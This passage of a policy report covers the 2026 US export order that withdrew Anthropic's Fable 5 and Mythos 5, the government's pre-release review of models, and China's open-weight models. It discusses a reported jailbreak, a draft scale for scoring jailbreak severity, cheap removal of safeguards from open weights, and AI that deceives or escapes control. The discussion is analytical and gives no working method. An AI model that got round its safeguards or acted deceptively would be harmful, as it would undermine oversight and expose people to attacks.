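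There are no reliable figures on how many customers moved to other suppliers. The think tank CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic sources". In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Both claims are predictions or impressions. The shutdown was a poor test of customers' loyalty because it was short and customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

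The order did little to stop the spread of the abilities in Amazon's report. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have found the same flaws with a cheaper American model or a Chinese one. There was more reason to restrict the full abilities of Mythos 5, because the July tests of Kimi K3 showed that the best closed models were still ahead. But Anthropic was already limiting Mythos 5 to selected partners, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would have given ordinary customers access to a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities. The order added protection only against an unreliable partner or a much worse jailbreak than the one Amazon reported.

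The order showed that the American government can have a frontier model withdrawn worldwide in less than a day. Lutnick published no criteria, and his first letter made no exception for allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it was "never a good idea to have one option". According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries before the order, so most of the foreigners who lost access lived in countries that the United States had no particular reason to exclude.

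Allied governments had little influence on what followed. Amodei and Trump both attended a meeting at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the leaders did not discuss the order. The White House and Anthropic settled it between themselves. The United States neither offered China anything nor asked anything of it, so the episode provides almost no evidence on whether rivals can agree.

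### A shutdown or a narrower remedy

The government's security case rests on what officials could know on 12 June. They had a report that ordinary users could reach part of a very dangerous model, and Anthropic would not commit to withdrawing it. A government can reverse a shutdown, but it cannot undo an attack or take back a capability once it has been copied. Writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that the cautious course is therefore to stop the export first and examine the technical evidence afterwards.

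Officials also wanted time to repair government systems. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the repairs were done, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. If that report is right, the systems did need repair. Bessent was particularly worried about attacks on banks.

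An export order was a strange tool for either purpose. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order formally allowed Americans to use both models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign customers. The order also shut out some of the company's own foreign researchers, who might have helped to fix the problem, and took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to repair their software. Moussouris argued that defenders need models to do what Amazon's researchers had asked, which was to find flaws.

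The eventual technical fix was much narrower than the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic could have done this with the model still on sale if officials had accepted the risk for about two weeks. Officials could also have restricted Fable 5 to vetted users, as they later did with Mythos 5, or required licences only for particular countries.

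Choosing between such remedies requires a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. The jailbreak Amazon found would probably score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the last, because Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. People could still reasonably disagree about the total score, and developers have a commercial interest in a lenient scale.

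Rasser therefore wants Congress to create an independent review agency with legal powers designed for emergencies, including remedies short of a shutdown. He objects that the government acted on one company's word about another without a trusted process for checking it, though he does not assume that Anthropic's technical claims were correct. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House raised similar concerns in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to have the order lifted. Days before the order, Amodei had himself called for a government power to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism.

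As it regained permission to sell Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing and research. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick presented some of the company's security commitments as conditions for lifting the controls. In terms of the ladder of appropriation, the government used a licence requirement to obtain access it had no clear power to compel.

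Other developers now know that refusing such access is risky. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for government review of new models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies that did not follow it knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

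## American government review of new models before release

The voluntary review system that Kessler mentioned to Congress comes from an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system lets officials see the most capable new models early and help decide who receives them first. Anthropic had voluntarily set up a similar arrangement two months earlier.

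### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. In the preceding weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several that programmers have since repaired. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting it.

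The first Glasswing partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which all maintain widely used software. Anthropic wanted them to finish repairing it before anyone hostile had a comparable tool, and set aside up to $100 million in free use for the work.

On 2 June, after several weeks of discussion with its partners and the American government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them was the slow part of the work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. In October it moved the partners into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

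### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after postponing an earlier version. That version would have asked developers to give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), reduced this to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order covers the review of new models and gives agencies 60 days to set it up. The order's purpose, stated in section 1, is to promote AI innovation and security together. Section 2, on defence, directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate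 finding and fixing flaws. Section 4 makes prosecuting AI-assisted hacking a priority.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **3(a)** | A classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models" | Where the threshold lies |
| **3(b)(i)** | Developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered | How long officials may take to answer |
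| **3(b)(ii)** | Developers can give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners | What agencies may do with the model during that time |
| **3(b)(iii)** | Developers and the government work together to select trusted partners for early access | Who qualifies, and how long everyone else must wait |
| **3(c)** | Nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" | Whether officials can hold up a release under other laws |

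The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not limit the time between that point and public release. The licensing clause, 3(c), limits only what section 3 authorises. It leaves in place the Commerce Department's export powers, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under clause 3(c) alone.

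The NSA's role in the review is awkward because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a model above its threshold is useful for both. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models they receive, but leaves the terms of those limits to the framework.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the agencies had finished designing it. In late June, the White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was the best path to a wide release as soon as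 possible, The Information reported. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), he wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, so the request delayed that launch by roughly 12 days or more.

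OpenAI presented the limited preview as part of its continuing work with the government, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company did not want government control of access to become the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners".

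In July CNBC reported that the government was deciding who could use both companies' restricted models. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which relays that report, officials had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but Altman's memo and the earlier dispute over Anthropic's partners make their account more credible. If their account is right, officials had more power over the lists than the order's language about working together suggests.

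### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish the text. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that developers can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the text states it does not restrict open models after release.

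According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies have read the framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The government has an obvious reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, or attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. That does not explain why the deadlines or the criteria for choosing partners need to be secret.

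The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. The administration had also begun asking developers for commitments about their internal controls. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

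Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the task force has to reconcile deeply divided factions in the Cabinet. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so its findings are due around February 2027.

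On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines under the accord. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The commitments are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the commitments concerns government access to models before release, which still rests on the June order and the August framework.

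### Whether this is licensing

Critics say the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank sees the June export order as an implicit threat to every developer that might refuse.

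The administration responds that developers take part voluntarily and that the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. When Trump signed the order, David Sacks argued that a 30-day period would let companies comply without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant for models with a marked jump in hacking ability, not for every new version.

The administration has a good legal case, because a developer that released a covered model without review would not break any rule in the order. But the critics better describe how review worked in practice, at least in June and July. Commerce had shown that it could impose a licence requirement on a particular model within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI waited for approval. The GPT-5.6 delay also counts against Sacks's prediction, though it happened before the final framework existed. It is hard to know how much pressure developers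 have felt since August, because neither the rules nor the government's decisions under them are public.

An informal system can be worse for a developer than an ordinary licensing law, which would usually include published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Both examples are hypothetical. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to hold back a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

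The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change. It argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake, because the agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers could assess the models instead, with federal agencies still making the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra assessment would take time, which matters if the whole review is supposed to fit into 30 days.

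### What a test of hacking ability can miss

The government selects models by their hacking ability rather than their size or cost. The classified test assesses this ability, and the NSA director compares the result with a threshold. Such a test could involve something like the simulated company network that British and American testers used on Kimi K3. Selecting models by ability avoids a weakness of thresholds based on training compute, which a developer with better methods can stay below while producing an equally dangerous model.

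The review's weakness is that hacking is only one of the abilities that could cause serious harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon even if it is mediocre at finding software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift away from AI safety concerns, such as whether systems act according to human values, and towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that behaves deceptively or escapes its developer's control could therefore fall outside the review if its hacking scores are low.

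The test would probably cover many general-purpose models with other dangerous abilities. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its broader ability in coding and reasoning, and progress in those areas tends to improve many other abilities. The test would be less likely to cover a specialised biology model. Even when a model is covered, the order does not direct anyone to test it for dangers unrelated to hacking.

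The timing of the review leaves another gap. The government gets access before a planned release, but by then the developer may have used the model internally for months, including to build its successor. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give officials information about a model's ability to help build other models, which a hacking test does not measure directly.

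### The effect on the spread of capabilities

The review delays access to a model but does not ban it. Government testers get access first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. The delay is useful if defenders repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model. If Anthropic was right that competitors would catch up in 6 to 12 months, the 30 days of government access would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. Much of the benefit depends on what happens after those 30 days, because finding flaws is now faster than repairing them.

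The framework is weakest on open models, which the administration chose to exempt and whose spread is hardest to reverse. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. That advantage would be small if American reviews usually took two weeks, but it would grow if reviews became so long or unpredictable that customers looked elsewhere.

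### Sharing models with other governments

Developers were already showing restricted models to allied governments before the June order. In April, OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). British officials also took part in the July tests that compared Kimi K3 with leading American closed models. Cooperation with at least one ally therefore continued after the export order, although the tests took place before the administration finished the framework.

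Conner considers it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which the order does not mention. If an allied testing institute can be a trusted partner, it may have to wait up to 30 days while American agencies use the model, but it can still examine the model before the public launch. If it has to wait for general release, customers will already be exposed to any dangers it finds. Access also matters to the international network of testing institutes, whose members need the same models to compare results.

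RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security. That could simplify bargaining between governments, since Washington could offer another country early access instead of leaving the decision to each company. But a foreign government cannot adopt a classified threshold as a common standard or check whether the United States applies it consistently. Rival countries have even less basis for cooperation, because the system offers them no access and places no requirements on their developers. Published criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would at least give allied institutes a basis for applying, provided that the criteria did not exclude foreign governments.

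## China's direction of its AI companies and its open-weight models

The American review system exempts open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Axios, sees a "huge overlap" between the best open-weight models and the best Chinese models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. So far it has let them continue, although it supervises them closely in other ways.

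### How the state steers its developers

The government sets priorities through published plans. Its 2017 AI plan already called for "open source and openness", and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help developers keep prices low while they lose money, according to a report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. Even with this support, China's largest technology companies spent less than $40 billion on AI in 2025, while their four largest American counterparts spent at least $350 billion, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Developers also raise private money. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) raised $560 million and MiniMax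 $620 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Egypt Independent reported.

Within China, the state controls the content that AI models may produce for the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Courts are also imposing duties on companies that build on others' models. Just Security describes an infringement case in which a court held that a company profiting directly from AI-generated content had a duty of care regarding that content.

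China's policy of military-civil fusion calls for the armed forces to draw on civilian technology. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, for allegedly aiding military modernisation. The company denied the allegation. Open weights make such links harder to trace, because the military can download a model, run it offline and adapt it to classified data without a contract. It also doesn't have to negotiate terms of use, unlike the Pentagon, which had to do so with Anthropic.

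The state controls people and ownership less formally. Press reports in March 2025 said that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, and that DeepSeek had kept some employees' passports. The government has not issued this advice as a published rule, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it covers. The state also reviews foreign purchases, even of companies that have left China. After Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, an AI agent developer that was founded in China and later moved to Singapore, Beijing opened a review that could undo the deal.

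In mid-2026 the commerce ministry also discussed tighter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Quartz (2026), the talks covered treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI companies.

### The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the thresholds.

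| Treatment | What the draft covers |
|---|---|
| **Export banned** | Models trained on what the state calls its "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| **Licence required** | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranked in the world's top ten; advanced agents; designs for AI chips |
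| **Automatic licence or similar** | New open-source releases; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad |
| **Outside the controls** | Use through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model); technology already published |

The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

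Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before transferring a listed technology abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The account describes the automatic licence as, in effect, permission granted on filing.

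Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Under the draft, a successor of the same size would need a licence but would get one automatically. The immediate effect on open models would therefore be small, but the ministry would learn of each major release beforehand and could later end automatic approval. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that exempting APIs could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad under greater oversight.

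### Why Beijing lets companies give their models away

A shortage of computing power explains much of why Chinese developers publish their models' weights. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five per cent of America's computing power. A developer with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. If it publishes the weights of its current model, other companies can run that model on their own hardware. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to a leading model, which matters because it takes about four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

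Differences between companies support this explanation. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Both can serve many customers themselves, and Alibaba also wants to sell them other cloud services. Start-ups with less hardware have mostly published their best models. The same government oversees all these companies, so their own circumstances must account for much of the difference. The pattern is imperfect, since Alibaba resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

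Companies also have commercial reasons to publish model weights, whatever the government wants, because publication brings customers and prestige. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu director, said the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a similar change at Baidu.

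The House committees believe the Chinese state is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on its technology. They cite researchers at a state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, also expects countries that adopt Chinese models to adopt Chinese technical standards. These writings show that some Chinese academics expect open-weight releases to tie other countries to Chinese technology, but academics do not set policy.

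Open weights also do little to make foreign users dependent on China. The United States had Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide in a day, but China could not take back a copy of Kimi K3 already downloaded to a server in Brazil. Its leverage would come from later versions and from licences such as the new ones that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A customer who disliked those terms could keep using the old model but would gradually fall behind. The companies' pursuit of market share and their limited computing power therefore explain the releases better than a plan for control abroad, though the government has good reason to encourage any influence they bring.

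### What might make Beijing stop

Chinese scholars have proposed sorting models by risk. At a roundtable convened by a division of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested requiring only registration for ordinary open-source technology, requiring a security assessment and export control for frontier technology, and in principle keeping the most sensitive technology unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities.

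Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a cyber disaster or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. Trailing American developers may also reassure officials, because if a new kind of danger is likely to appear in an American model first, Beijing may have time to block a Chinese release.

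Webster asked in August whether Beijing would tolerate an open model as capable as Mythos. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. The ministries' draft, published in October, still offered automatic licences for open releases, so the ministries evidently did not consider that level of hacking ability enough reason for a general ban.

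The new registration system could still make an international agreement easier to carry out. If China promised to withhold the weights of models above some threshold, it would already have an office that developers must notify. China's proposed limit of 10²⁶ operations also matches the one in the United States' abandoned control on closed weights. But Beijing has not offered to stop open releases, and stopping them would hurt its start-ups more than their American competitors, which already keep their best models closed.

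### What the tests of Kimi K3 measured

America's CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, after its launch on the 16th but before its weights were published for anyone to download.

The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The tester gives the model a known flaw and records how far it gets towards an attack, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the best closed models reached about half the time.

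The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Several features of the tests limit what these figures can show:

- **Easy conditions.** The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had put in a route to follow. The model also started with access to the network. A real company with competent security staff would be harder to attack.
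- **Few tests.** The testers could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than those of other models.
- **Different safeguards.** The American models ran without their usual safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 kept its own, which did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The difference in safeguards matters most for proliferation. A criminal cannot normally use the full ability of a closed American model, so a weaker model that does not refuse may be more useful to him. Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards further, since someone with the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House report. The report also describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The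 attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports. Investigators cannot identify the attacker from the tool's origin, but the case suggests that open models are already good enough for some serious crimes.

### How many months behind

The usual estimate is that China trails the United States by about six months. Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, gave that figure in January 2026, according to Axios. Webster calls it the consensus in Silicon Valley, though both the figure and the consensus are informed judgements rather than measurements.

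A more systematic method starts with a common scale. CAISI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^((score A − score B) ÷ 400)

If a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10 on the same tasks, so it solves about one in eleven. To express the gap in months, an analyst can draw a line through the best American scores over time and find when it passed the Chinese model's score. If the American line rises by 600 points a year, a Chinese model 300 points below it is six months behind. If American progress became twice as fast, the same 300 points would equal three months, even though the Chinese model had not improved.

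Estimates of the gap also depend on what people compare. When Liang put China two years behind, he was describing the consequences of having less computing power, not comparing test scores. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap might not have narrowed at all. Comparisons of public releases can understate the gap because American developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

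The House committees conclude that China's six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity, but their own example hardly supports this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and the comparable Zhipu model appeared in the September findings, a lag of about five months. The more important change is that, five months after Anthropic had judged a level of hacking ability too dangerous for general release, people could download a model with similar ability.

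### Distillation

Distillation lets Chinese developers get some of the benefit of American chips without buying or renting them, because the American developer's hardware produces the answers they train on. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and similar evidence. The House report says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from.

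The Chinese government rejects such accusations. DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in *Nature* in 2025, saying it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written. That could explain some resemblance between the models, but it does not address the accounts that Anthropic later described in its report.

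Anthropic's figures are evidence of large-scale copying, but they do not measure how much ability the copying transferred. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), 16 million exchanges would supply 16 billion tokens. Developers commonly use more than ten trillion tokens in a large model's main training, so the exchanges would add less than 0.2 per cent. They could still matter a lot in later training, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach skills such as programming.

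Distillation may also work badly for skills that the original model refuses to demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could help explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If distillation did cause that weakness, it did not persist among all Chinese developers, because Zhipu's model reportedly did better two months later. Blocking suspicious accounts would probably slow some Chinese developers but would not stop their own research.

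### Chinese models in American companies

American companies have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the work. The House investigation looked at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs it on servers in the United States and had not paid a Chinese developer.

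Nobody knows how many other companies do the same, because a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and put it inside another product without telling customers where it came from. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Downloads are an unreliable measure of use, because one person may download many models and never use them, while one copy can serve millions of customers.

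The committees' two Republican chairmen compare this with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The comparison works well for the cost of replacement but less well for espionage, because a model running on an American company's own servers need not send anything to China. The model could still contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, though the company could reduce that risk by limiting which data and systems it can access.

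### American measures against Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered several restrictions on Chinese models. In 2025 it discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed using the Entity List and supply chain rules. After Kimi K3 appeared, some officials renewed their efforts to ban advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Zhipu's case suggests that adding a company to the Entity List achieves little by itself, since people can still download its models.

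The government's public steps have been milder. Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, issued a joint advisory in September, which the House committees used in their review. That month Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House report of November makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring better records of which models a product contains, and funding an American open-weight alternative.

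The alternative most directly addresses the reason companies choose Chinese models. A ban would mostly affect law-abiding American businesses. Hackers would ignore it, and companies in other countries could keep using models their American competitors had to give up.

The United States has tried before to control software that is easy to copy. In the early 1990s it restricted the export of strong encryption by classing it as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters published the program's source code as a book, which they could lawfully export and others could scan back into a computer. American companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad,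 and in 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted with one of them. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

Frontier weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but much harder to run. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, whereas Kimi K3's weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte per parameter. That is about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Governments can therefore limit how many copies an attacker runs by controlling access to hardware, although a small company or a criminal group could afford to rent ten chips.

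## How states without frontier developers have responded

Most governments can neither build a frontier model nor stop an American or Chinese company from withdrawing one. When the June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, America's allies lost access to them at the same time as everyone else.

### Why a hub gives power and drives others away

In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states can exploit this kind of dependence. Global economic networks tend to form around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). They studied the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

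Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where they see the hub as a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect because it cut off access to the hub. The panopticon effect would occur if an American agency read what foreign ministries type into American models.

The hardware is just as concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. These figures count chips by location, not by who rents them.

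Cutting off access to a hub also weakens the hub, because each cut-off gives customers a reason to leave. How quickly they leave depends on whether they have an alternative.

### Reactions to the shutdown

At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron asked the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off at will, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also said France would invest more in its own industry in case cooperation broke down. *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI”* (Jucan, 2026) reported that his government promised roughly €655 million more for AI that week and said it would end a contract with the American data company Palantir. Macron was still calling for more public and private investment in December, according to Euronews' *Macron urges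 Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

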